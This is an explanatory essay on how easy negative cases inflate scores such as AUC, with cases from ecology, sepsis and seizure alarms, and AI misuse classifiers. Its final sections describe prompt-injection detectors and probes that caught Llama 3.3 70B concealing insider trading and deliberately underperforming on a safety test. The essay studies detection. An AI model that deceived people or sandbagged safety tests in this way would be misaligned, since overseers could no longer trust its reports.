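Baldwin and Kain's circular rain forecasts help explain why wide maps favour oversized predictions. In their layout where rain covers about 3% of the map, doubling the forecast circle's radius makes it cover all the rain and raises the Peirce score from 0.37 to 0.90. The forecast area is then four times as large as the rain area, but the critical success index rises only from 0.24 to 0.25.

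However, drawing pseudo-absences from farther away does not always improve a model's measured performance. VanDerWal, Shoo and colleagues (2009), in *Selecting pseudo-absence data for presence-only distribution modeling*, varied the area used to fit models of 12 species from the Australian Wet Tropics. Performance was best at an intermediate distance and worse when the area was narrower or broader. As the area grew, two variables came to dominate the models. This would be expected if a couple of coarse measurements were enough to separate the species' surroundings from distant land, so that fitting put little weight on finer differences nearby.

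Whitford, Shipley and McGuire (2024), in *The influence of the number and distribution of background points*, ran a broader test on 20 North American vertebrates and 6 simulated species. They tried 125 combinations of the number of comparison points, the size of a zone around the records and the share of points drawn from that zone. Models with few points from the zone matched expert range maps well but greatly overpredicted the species' range. Models with a moderate or high share overpredicted less and worked better in new areas. Whitford and colleagues reported AUC only to allow comparison with other studies.

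AUC can also vary widely between maps whose predicted probabilities are equally accurate. Jiménez-Valverde, Acevedo and colleagues (2013), in *Discrimination capacity in species distribution models*, simulated 10,000 sites with calibrated probabilities. AUC was 0.83 when the probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Removing most of the sites with intermediate probabilities raised AUC to as high as 0.96, and removing most of those near 0 and 1 lowered it to as low as 0.59, though calibration stayed equally good. Jiménez-Valverde and colleagues conclude that AUC is meaningful only for one species in one area at one time.

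### Who needs the wide map

Ecologists who use wide maps can reply that telling suitable regions from unsuitable ones is a real ability. Plant health inspectors need it to judge whether a foreign beetle could settle in a new country, and so does anyone asking where a species might live in a warmer climate. *Predicting the Fate of Biodiversity Using Species’ Distribution Models* (2012) warns that drawing pseudo-absences from a restricted region can be a serious error in climate projections, although very wide areas make a model less able to capture fine-scale conditions.

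The same ability is of little use to a biologist choosing which valleys to search within a known range, or to a planner comparing neighbouring sites for a reserve. Barve and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly predicts no polar bears in the tropics.

Even for the inspector, a test over a wide area can count correct predictions as wrong, because a species may be absent from suitable land that it has never reached. Barve and colleagues gave their invented species a twin with identical climate needs on the other side of a barrier. A model that correctly rated the twin's land as suitable would be scored as giving false alarms there. They recommend fitting and testing models only within the area the species could have reached over the relevant period. This restriction resembles the radar mask for tornado warnings, but researchers must first work out the area from barriers and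 past climates.

A simple rule can earn some of the score on a wide-area test without any model. Hijmans (2012), in *Cross-validation of species distribution models*, compared two common methods, MaxEnt and Bioclim, with a rule that used only the distance to the nearest known records and ignored climate. Across 226 species from six regions, the distance rule had a higher AUC than MaxEnt for 45% of species and than Bioclim for 67%. It serves as the same kind of check as the climate-only forecast that Hamill and Juras recommend.

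Hijmans then paired each test presence with an absence about as far from the records used to fit the models. The distance rule's AUC fell to about 0.5. The models' AUCs also fell sharply, and the ranking of species by AUC changed, so the original scores were a poor guide to which species the models predicted well. Matching by distance suits the biologist choosing between valleys, but the inspector would learn more from testing the model in a country the beetle has already invaded.

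## Medical tests and alarms in long patient recordings

Healthy people can pad a medical study with easy negatives. Researchers often try out a new diagnostic test on patients with a confirmed disease and on healthy volunteers, and almost any sign of illness separates the two groups. In practice, doctors usually order the test for people with symptoms, so the hard negatives are patients who have the same symptoms because of a different disease. Epidemiologists call the error that comes from studying the wrong part of the spectrum of patients spectrum bias. It can also affect the positive cases, which in such studies are often severe and easy to detect.

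### Healthy volunteers as controls

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and doctors can confuse it with inflammation from other causes. *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis*, a review of a blood test for sepsis, reported a pooled AUC of 0.85 for four trials where every control had inflammation without an infection, and 0.90 for six trials that also included healthy controls. Under the mixture rule, the AUC would rise this much if a third of the controls were healthy people whom the test ranked below every sepsis patient. The reviewers called the two figures similar and did not test the difference, and the two sets of trials may have differed in other ways.

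*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* summarizes two larger projects that measured the effect across many tests. Both used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is ad / bc in the letters of the two-by-two table. It has no upper limit, and doubling the correct negatives doubles it. The relative diagnostic odds ratio is the odds ratio in studies with a particular flaw divided by the odds ratio in studies without it. It is above 1 if the flaw makes tests look better.

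Lijmer and colleagues (1999) analysed 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests from 184 studies. Evaluations that used patients with the disease and a separate control group had odds ratios 3.0 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) as those that used an ordinary clinical population. For a test with a hit rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, tripling the odds ratio is equivalent to cutting the false positive rate to 7.7% with the hit rate unchanged. Adding enough easy controls to triple the number of correct negatives would have the same effect.

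Rutjes and colleagues (2006) examined 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which Lijmer's group had used, and allowed the effect of each flaw to vary from one meta-analysis to another. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had odds ratios 4.9 times as high as studies without this design, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so judging by this result alone, the design could still have no effect. Only five studies had used it. They covered a blood test for bacterial infection, where the overestimate was severe, and a questionnaire about alcohol abuse, where it was much smaller. Lijmer's earlier figure of 3.0 is better supported, though it covers all separate control groups, not only healthy ones. Neither figure shows how much of the inflation comes from easy controls and how much from easy cases.

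Rutjes and colleagues also found something like the reverse of padding. Studies that enrolled patients because a doctor had referred them for the test had about half the odds ratio of studies that enrolled them based on their symptoms (0.5, with an interval of 0.3 to 0.9). They guessed that doctors skip the test for patients who almost certainly have the disease or almost certainly don't, so the patients who get tested are mostly difficult cases.

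### Seizures in days of brain recordings

Hospitals monitor people with epilepsy by electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, often for several days. A program that searches the recording for seizures has many hours of normal signal to classify correctly. If every second counts as a case, even a specificity of 99.9%, meaning a false positive rate of 0.1%, produces about 86 false positives in the 86,400 seconds of a day. The same specificity can mean a false alarm every 17 minutes on average if those seconds are scattered, or one or two a day if they come in runs of a minute.

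*SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard for scoring seizure detectors that leaves out specificity and accuracy, because both come out extremely high when seizures are rare. Its event-based scoring counts each seizure once. A seizure is a hit if any part of an alarm falls between 30 seconds before it starts and 60 seconds after it ends, and an alarm entirely outside these windows is a false alarm. The rules merge alarms less than 90 seconds apart and split any that last longer than five minutes. The scoring does not count correct negatives, and it reports the hit rate, precision, F1 and number of false alarms per day.

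Dan and colleagues admit that these settings are somewhat arbitrary, but splitting long alarms prevents a detector from getting credit for a single correct alarm by leaving its alarm on all day, like the imaginary year-long tornado warning. A continuous alarm instead counts as 288 alarms a day, nearly all of them false. A detector that never raises an alarm gains nothing either. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), which tests language-model agents on EEG analysis, scores seizures in a similar way, and a model that never detects one gets an F1 of 0.

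In a 2025 contest, Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues applied the standard to 28 algorithms, testing them on 4,360 hours of unpublished recordings from 65 patients, with 398 seizures (*Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*, 2025). If the seizures lasted a minute and a half on average, a detector that never gave an alarm would have been right 99.8% of the time. The winning algorithm caught 37% of the seizures, and 29% of its alarms were right.

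| Algorithm | Hit rate | Precision | False alarms per day | Peirce, if each false alarm lasts a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sz Transformer (winner) | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 0.58 | 0.21 | 14 | 0.57 |
| SeizFormer | 0.77 | 0.02 | 83 | 0.71 |

The last column subtracts the share of the day spent under false alarms from the hit rate. SeizFormer is far ahead by that measure, although it gives a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Another entry, STORM, caught 99% of the seizures but gave 290 false alarms a day, which is about what a continuous alarm would score.

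Event-based scoring stops quiet seconds from padding the score, but precision and F1 still depend on how often seizures happen. Every patient in the contest had at least one seizure in hospital, and the recordings contain about 2.2 a day. Suppose someone who has one seizure a month used the winning algorithm at home, and it performed just as well there. It would catch 37% of the seizures and give about 40 false alarms a month, which is roughly 110 false alarms for every seizure it caught.

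The same dependence probably explains part of why nearly all the developers had reported much better F1 scores on data they chose themselves. Dan and colleagues suggest that the contest's recordings were harder, partly because they included children and patients who could move around. But seizures are also about 30 times as frequent in the Temple University corpus, one of the public collections that developers could train on, as in the contest's recordings. A detector that catches 60% of seizures and gives a false alarm every two hours would have a precision of 77% at the corpus's seizure frequency and 10% at the contest's.

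The number of false alarms per day does not depend on how often seizures happen. *RobustSeiz* (2026), an audit of seizure detectors, reports it separately from F1 because it determines whether clinicians will accept a detector. Easy hours can still pad this measure, because if most false alarms come while patients are awake and moving, adding nights of recording lowers the daily rate. The rate describes what a ward or a family would experience only if the recordings cover ordinary whole days.

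Scores also depend on how patients' results are combined. *RobustSeiz* pools the counts from all patients before calculating a score, while the contest calculated a score for each patient and averaged them. At 2.2 seizures a day, DeepSOZ-HEM's hit rate implies about 1.3 correct alarms a day against 14 false ones. Its pooled precision would be roughly 8%, compared with the per-patient average of 21%, presumably because a minority of patients had most of the false alarms.

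### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis alarms use ordinary hospital records. The best known comes from Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software is common in US hospitals. Several times an hour, the alarm gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, and it alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses.

Epic's own tests of the first version of its sepsis model put the AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63 for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of them with sepsis. The model flagged 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. In 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies of this version and reported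 a combined AUC of 0.65. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers attributed the gap to different definitions of when sepsis begins, and called Epic's definition, which is based on billing codes, imprecise.

The Michigan researchers scored each stay once and reported the resulting AUC as their main result, but they also scored predictions over the next 4 to 24 hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, made the same comparison for Epic's second version, released in 2022, using 227,091 stays in four US health systems. In each system, they set the threshold so that the model flagged 60% of the stays with sepsis before sepsis began.

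| Range across four health systems | Per stay | Per prediction, next 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.25–0.44 |
| False positive rate | 0.04–0.17 | 0.03–0.07 |
| Precision | 0.13–0.26 | 0.02–0.04 |

Scoring every prediction, rather than each stay as a whole, adds a huge number of negative cases. At Michigan this cut the false positive rate from 17% to 4%, because whole-stay scoring counts an entire stay without sepsis as a false alarm if a single score passes the threshold. But AUC fell in all four systems, which padding alone would not cause. Scoring every prediction also makes the events harder to detect, because each prediction in the four hours before sepsis counts as a separate event, including those made before the score had risen.

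*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reported a much wider gap. On 31,951 stays in the Boston area, the second version had an AUC of 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per prediction. The per-stay method used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. A longer period gives more chances of a false alarm, which should lower the model's AUC, but half the patients without sepsis left within five hours, so their periods were shorter than eight hours. The method also ignored false alarms given to sepsis patients more than eight hours before onset.

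The 0.62 is an average of separate AUCs for each hour since admission, so it compares patients only with others at the same stage. Most sepsis began within 12 hours of arrival, and the model gave most of its alerts early too. Pooling all hours would raise the AUC because of this shared timing, much as pooling rainy and dry places raises a forecaster's score for knowing the climate. Averaging by hour may be one reason the figure is so much lower than those of Wong and colleagues. Another is that the Boston hospitals had not retrained the model on their own patients.

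Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for several hours to avoid overloading staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced the alerts that would have come shortly before sepsis.

### Patients who went straight home

The clearest evidence of padding comes from Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They tested a locally trained copy of the second version of the sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits in the north-eastern United States, without showing its scores to doctors. Its AUC across all visits was 0.89. The emergency department sent the patient home in 68% of visits, and only 0.3% of those patients met the sepsis definition. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the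 AUC was 0.75.

The patients sent home make up 70% of all those without sepsis. If the model ranked sepsis patients above them 95% of the time, and above the other patients without sepsis 75% of the time, the mixture rule gives the reported 0.89. The Peirce score also drops, from 0.63 for all visits to about 0.38 for the admitted patients, even with a separate threshold chosen for each group. Nobody knows on arrival who will go home, so 0.89 may be the right figure for screening everyone at that point, but it is misleading for a doctor on a ward, whose patients were all ill enough to be admitted.

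An earlier study of nine hospitals found that Epic's model did worse where sepsis was more common and patients had more illnesses. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the researchers concluded that such models "may be most useful at lower-acuity hospitals", where patients are less ill. A higher AUC alone doesn't support that conclusion. In Dutta and colleagues' data, AUC was 0.95 for emergency patients whom nurses had rated less urgent, but only 30 of those 25,534 patients had sepsis, so an alarm for them would have very few cases to detect.

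### Alerts after the doctors had acted

A sepsis model can also look good because its events are too easy to detect. Doctors often suspect sepsis and order tests or antibiotics before the patient meets the formal definition. If the model's inputs include those orders, it can give high scores to patients whom doctors are already treating.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 77,582 stays at Michigan. The AUC was 0.87 when they used each patient's highest score from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they used only scores from before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. The hit rate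 fell from 79% to 38% to 20%.

Extra patients without sepsis can't explain that fall, because the share of stays with sepsis remained 4.9% throughout. But some of it comes from having less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that didn't use doctors' orders as inputs. Over the last step, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So roughly 0.09 of the 0.15 drop might have happened with any model.

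The second version depends much less on late alerts. In the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, using only scores from before doctors had acted lowered AUC by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in the model they studied when they used only scores from before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but leaving out the patients who went home lowered its AUC by 0.14. Easy patients therefore seem to be the larger problem for this version.

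Alerts may still seem more timely than they are when measured against the official onset time. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the usual definition of sepsis. The typical warning in the study by Dutta and colleagues came 3.4 hours before onset, which these clinicians might consider late.

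### ROC and precision-recall curves

Including the patients who went home raised the AUC of Epic's model from 0.75 to 0.89 but barely changed the area under its precision-recall curve, which was 0.26 for patients admitted through the emergency department and 0.24 for all visits. A precision-recall curve plots precision against the hit rate as the threshold changes. In 2015, Saito and Rehmsmeier argued that it is more informative than a ROC curve when events are rare, because a ROC curve can look excellent while most alarms are false. Many researchers have since adopted the broader rule that precision-recall area is the better way to compare models whenever events are rare.

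McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the broader rule is wrong. They write both areas in a similar form. Set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen event, and let F be the false positive rate there and A the share of all cases that score above it. With p for the base rate, and averaging over all events,

AUC = 1 − average of F

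precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − p) × average of (F / A).

The share of alarms that are false is (1 − p)F / A, so the second area is an average precision. The formulas also show which kind of padding each area resists.

| Added negatives | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, scoring below every event | Rises towards 1 | Unchanged |
| As hard as the existing ones | Unchanged | Falls towards 0 |

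The precision-recall area therefore responds to added negatives just as precision does at a single threshold.

Some researchers divide the precision-recall area by the base rate, the score expected from random guessing, to show how far a model beats chance. But this lets negative-case padding inflate the score again. By this measure, the sepsis model is 8 times as good as chance for all visits but only 2.6 times as good for patients admitted through the emergency department.

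McDermott and colleagues write mainly about choosing between models. Suppose a model ranks a patient without sepsis just above one with it. Swapping the two raises AUC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but raises the precision-recall area more if they are near the top. The precision-recall area therefore suits a hospital whose staff can visit only the few patients with the highest scores. It is a poor guide where missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm, because the missed cases have low scores. The rarity of the event doesn't determine which situation a hospital is in.

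The preference for high scores can also favour groups in which the event is common. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1% in two groups, McDermott and colleagues repeatedly made random changes to a model's ranking and kept the best result. Choosing by AUC improved the ranking in both groups, but choosing by precision-recall area made it worse in the group with the lower base rate. On real data, the results were mixed when the groups had similar base rates, but followed the same pattern when the rates were far apart.

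Their argument is convincing for two models tested on the same cases, but a padded AUC can still be misleading when comparing them. If both models rank every easy negative below every event, padding shrinks the difference between their AUCs without changing the order. But real models make some mistakes on easy negatives, and these can reverse the order. When nine in ten negatives are easy, a model whose AUC is 0.10 higher on the hard negatives will have a lower overall AUC than a model whose AUC is 0.012 higher on the easy ones.

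## Detectors of misuse and deception in language models

Nearly all the conversations that AI companies screen for misuse are harmless. A misuse classifier is meant to flag the few in which someone wants help with, say, making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. A false alarm can cut off an answer or end a session, so developers usually report how often their classifier flags harmless conversations. That rate depends on which harmless conversations they tested, just as the accuracy of a diagnostic test depends on whether the controls were healthy.

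### How a classifier scores a conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard that the AI company Anthropic built around its Claude models, using two more language models trained as classifiers. One scores the user's message. The other scores Claude's answer as it appears, estimating after each token (a word or piece of a word) the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system blocks the exchange if any score passes its threshold, so one high score among the hundreds given to a long answer is enough to stop it.

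Running extra language models on every conversation is expensive. A cheaper method uses activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes each token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) combines the two methods in Anthropic's successor system. A linear probe scores every conversation, and its scores are smoothed so that one odd token does not trigger a flag. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and blocking then depends on a weighted average of the two scores.

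Developers choose the threshold by testing the classifier on harmful and harmless text. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within certain limits. For example, the safeguard could raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn chats from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and by at most five points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Cunningham and colleagues set most of the classifiers they compared to flag 0.1% of WildChat.

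### Three kinds of harmless request

These tests use three kinds of negatives. Ordinary traffic consists of everyday requests, such as for a recipe or help with a spreadsheet, and most of it is easy to classify as harmless. Harmless requests on sensitive subjects are harder, because a chemistry student or a network administrator uses many of the same words as someone planning an attack. Adversarially chosen requests are harmless ones that a tester picked or wrote because they resemble attacks. These are often the hardest, but nobody knows how common such requests are in real use.

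Most published figures are for ordinary traffic. An early version of Anthropic's safeguard, which its developers tuned to put stopping attacks ahead of almost everything else, refused about 44% of such traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a version aimed at chemical weapons, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a test on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. The successor system flagged 0.05% of traffic in a month-long trial that ended on 1 January 2026.

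Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, a nearly eightfold difference, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.05% is the share of traffic flagged, the 0.38% is an increase in refusals, and the two systems covered different subjects. Cunningham and colleagues also report a refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older two-classifier design, and compared with that, the rate fell by about a third. The 0.05% includes any real misuse that the system caught, so it is an upper limit on false alarms as a share of traffic.

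Sharma and colleagues also tested their classifiers on chemistry exam questions, where every alarm is false. The false positive rate was 1.5% on the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of school and college exam questions, and 26% on those in GPQA, which are at postgraduate level. These rates are consistent with the 0.38 points for ordinary traffic if questions like those in GPQA make up less than about 1.5% of that traffic. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers they compared it with, although they had set all of them to flag the same share of WildChat.

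For computer security, two developers have published false-positive rates for different kinds of negatives. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested both probes for Google's Gemini models and Gemini models prompted to act as classifiers. Their negatives were ordinary coding requests, harmless security requests chosen by security experts, and harmless conversations written to resemble attacks that develop over several turns. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe Iris, a probe built by Reflection AI. They set its threshold to flag either 1% or 5% of a deliberately challenging set of harmless sessions, then tested it on 3,217 ordinary coding sessions and 750 harmless security requests.

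| False positive rate | Ordinary coding | Harmless security requests | Written to resemble attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% |
| Gemini probe designed by automated search | 0.1% | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| Iris, 1% setting | 0.09% | 2.0% | |
| Iris, 5% setting | 0.56% | 5.7% | |

Each detector's false positive rate is at least about ten times as high on harmless security requests as on ordinary coding. At its 5% setting, Iris flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions in its developers' main test. Someone who knows only that Iris has a "5% false positive rate" would overestimate its false alarms in everyday coding roughly ninefold.

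The ranking of the detectors can also change with the mix of harmless traffic. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives fewer false alarms than the chosen probe on ordinary coding but about twice as many on security requests. Flash therefore gives fewer false alarms overall only when security requests make up less than about 5% of harmless traffic.

Kramár and colleagues dealt with this choice by weighting the false positive rate on ordinary traffic by 50, the miss rate by 5 and the false positive rate on hard negatives by 2. For false positives, weights of 50 and 2 are equivalent to pooling all harmless requests in a test where one in 26 is a hard negative. The real share may be higher or lower, depending on the service. Readers can change the weights because the paper reports them, which is rarely possible with a pooled rate. However, they list no hard negatives in the data they used to set the thresholds,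 so the weight of 2 affects the final error score but apparently didn't affect how readily the probes raise alarms.

The false-alarm rates for hard negatives are also much less certain. The ordinary coding test contains about 33,000 prompts, but the percentages for the other two sets are consistent with totals of only 149 and 61. If those are the totals, the chosen probe's 6.7% rate comes from 10 false alarms (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 12%), and its 11.5% rate comes from 7 (roughly 6% to 22%).

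Alfano and colleagues divided each session into pieces, and a language model labelled each piece by working through a set of policy questions. If the possible answers led to different verdicts, the piece got no label and did not count in the main test. Leaving out such pieces is sensible for training, since a probe learns little from an unreliable label. But the pieces that a careful labeller cannot settle are probably also the hardest for the probe, so leaving them out of the test probably makes the probe look better at telling harmful from harmless. Similarly, ecologists found that removing sites of intermediate suitability raised the AUC of their simulated species maps.

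### One false alarm in a thousand

Suppose a classifier screens a million harmless conversations, 1% of them on sensitive subjects, and flags 0.1% of the total, or 1,000 conversations. If all 1,000 are among the 10,000 on sensitive subjects, the false positive rate is 10% on those subjects and zero on the rest. In general, the false positive rate on hard negatives can be as high as the overall rate divided by the share of negatives that are hard.

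The 0.1% still measures the burden on users as a whole. False alarms interrupt a thousand conversations in every million, whichever conversations they fall on, and if staff review the alarms, they have a thousand false ones to read. But the average is a poor guide to how often any particular person is interrupted. Someone who asks only for recipes is never interrupted, while a toxicologist who asks only about poisons is interrupted in one conversation in ten.

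The overall false positive rate does not measure how well a classifier tells harmful requests from similar harmless ones. Suppose a classifier recognizes only a sensitive subject and flags every conversation about it. If all the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones are on that subject, the hit rate is 100% and the false positive rate is 1%. This gives a Peirce score of 0.99 and an AUC of 0.995, counting ties as half. Among conversations on the subject, however, the classifier flags everything, so its Peirce score is 0 and its AUC is 0.5.

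Developers often report the hit rate at a fixed, low false positive rate instead of AUC. Padding inflates that figure too, because it allows a lower threshold. In the table below, the scores of harmful conversations and hard negatives follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and their means are two standard deviations apart. The classifier never flags an easy negative, and the developer sets the threshold to flag 0.1% of all harmless conversations in the test.

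| Share of negatives that are hard | False positive rate on hard negatives | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 14% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 76% |
| 1 in 200 | 20% | 88% |

The classifier is the same in every row. Padding the seasonal hazard detector's test with easy days didn't change the alarms people received, because the threshold stayed fixed. Here the padding lowers the threshold, so the classifier catches more attackers but also interrupts more toxicologists. A company may reasonably want that outcome if it has looked at both rates. But a hit rate "at 0.1% false positives" from a company whose users mostly want recipes is not comparable with the same figure from a company that serves laboratories.

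### PIDS-Bench

The largest differences between ordinary and hard negatives in this section come from detectors of prompt injection. A prompt injection is text, often inside a document or web page, meant to override a language model's instructions. Many applications put a detector in front of the model to block such text. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven of these detectors and a simple list of keyword rules, and reported a separate false positive rate for hard benign prompts.

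They collected 1,472 of these prompts, 872 of them from public collections of instructions and conversations, filtered for subjects such as security and system prompts. The other 600 were written for the test, with wording close to that of an attack but no attempt to manipulate a model. Two people independently checked whether 200 of the prompts were benign and disagreed on only one, so labeling errors cannot explain much of the results that follow.

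Shire and Kim trained three of the detectors themselves. Two of them, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, are small language models, and the third is a word-frequency model that gives weights to words and pairs of words. The table shows false positive rates at a threshold of 0.5, averaged over five training runs.

| Detector | F1 on the main test | Ordinary prompts | Hard prompts from public collections | Hard prompts written for the test |
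|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.99 | 1.2% | 31% | 48% |
| DistilBERT | 0.98 | 2.5% | 46% | 48% |
| Word frequencies | 0.97 | 5.1% | 46% | 33% |

The contrast was even larger for the keyword rules, which produced no false alarms on the 1,848 ordinary prompts in the main test but flagged 23% of the hard harmless prompts. They caught only 3.5% of the attacks, so they were more likely to flag a harmless discussion of security than a real injection.

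Shire and Kim then tested whether changing the threshold could give an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of at most 10% on the hard prompts from public collections. No threshold did so for any of the three detectors in any training run. With F1 held at 0.95 or above, the lowest false positive rates averaged 23% for DeBERTa, 28% for DistilBERT and 24% for the word-frequency model. In one DeBERTa run, 32% of the hard prompts scored above 0.9, so even a very strict threshold would have left many false alarms.

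Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless prompts with security-related wording to the training data. DeBERTa's false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on the hard prompts written for the test, but barely changed on those from public collections (31.4% to 31.0%). DistilBERT's rate fell from 48% to 1.2% on the first kind and from 46% to 39% on the second, although the smaller drop may be due to chance. When they added 100, 200 or 300 prompts instead, the rate on public prompts did not improve steadily as the number grew and stayed far above 10%. They did not try training on hard prompts from the public collections, which might work better.

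This experiment shows how hard negatives can become padding. DeBERTa's false positive rate on all 1,472 prompts fell from 38% to 18%, and a developer who reported only that figure could claim to have halved the problem. But the whole improvement came from the 600 prompts that resembled the new training data. Training had made those prompts easy negatives, and they diluted the 872 that were still hard.

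The false positive rate for harmless prompts on sensitive subjects also depends on which prompts are chosen, so no single rate is correct. Among the prompts from public collections, DeBERTa's false positive rate was 37% for LMSYS, a collection of real chatbot conversations, 18% for OpenAssistant and 5% for Dolly. It was 59% for prompts phrased as certain kinds of instruction, such as asking the model to play a role, and 25% for the rest. Shire and Kim describe these as stress tests, not estimates of how a working detector would perform.

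The easy prompts still matter in practice. If 1% of harmless prompts were like the hard ones from public collections, DeBERTa's overall false positive rate would rise only from about 1.2% to 1.5%, and four in five false alarms would come from easy prompts. Hard prompts that make up 1% of harmless traffic can therefore account for all of the false alarms, as in the example of the million conversations, or only a fifth. A developer can show which is the case by publishing the false positive rates on easy and hard prompts, along with the mix of traffic.

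The benchmark's main test contains slightly more attacks than harmless prompts, which inflates precision and F1. Shire and Kim calculate that DeBERTa's precision would be 89% if one prompt in ten were an attack, but 7% if one in a thousand were. DistilBERT's would fall from 81% to 4%. Both calculations match the false positive rates on ordinary prompts, so a service with many security users should expect even lower precision.

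### Detecting text written by AI

A false alarm from a program that detects AI-written text can get a student punished for honest work. Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025), in *Beyond Easy Wins*, argue that AUC is therefore a poor way to compare such programs. AUC gives equal weight to every part of the ROC curve, including the parts with false positive rates of 30% or 50%, which no school could accept.

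Ayoobi and colleagues propose a weighted AUC in which the weight halves with every five-point rise in the false positive rate. About half of the total weight falls on rates below 5%, and random guessing scores about 0.07 instead of 0.5. They multiply the weighted AUC by a measure of stability. For each kind of writing or each AI model, they find the threshold with the best Peirce score and note the false positive rate there. The more these rates vary, the lower the stability, and a standard deviation of ten percentage points halves the final score. They report that some detectors with different AUCs are about equally useful by this combined score.

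The weighting fixes one fault of AUC, but padding can still inflate the weighted AUC. If the hit rate on hard texts is always the fourth root of the false positive rate, AUC is 0.80 and the weighted AUC is 0.47. When nine in ten human texts are so easy that they score below every AI-written text, AUC rises to 0.98 and the weighted AUC to 0.80. Adding easy texts cuts every false positive rate to a tenth of its value on the hard ones, which moves more of the curve into the heavily weighted region.

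For their negatives, Ayoobi and colleagues collected 87,500 human texts from before 2021, including news, product reviews, scientific abstracts and encyclopedia articles. They had seven language models rephrase these texts, so the human and AI texts cover the same subjects and a detector cannot do well by recognizing the subject alone. But the benchmark grades only its AI-written texts by difficulty. People whose own writing looks machine-made are presumably most at risk of a false accusation, and a test would need a separate false positive rate for them.

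### Deception detectors and their honest cases

The same question about negatives applies to detectors of deception by the model itself. Researchers want to detect when a language model misleads someone on purpose, and some hope to find signs of this in its activations even when the text looks innocent. The negatives are honest responses, which can come from ordinary chats or from situations where the model had a reason to lie.

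Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used both kinds in *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025). They trained linear probes on simple examples, such as responses from a model told to be honest or to deceive. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, including ones where Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The AUC between honest and deceptive responses ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, depending on the test. With a threshold that flagged 1% of responses in chats unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

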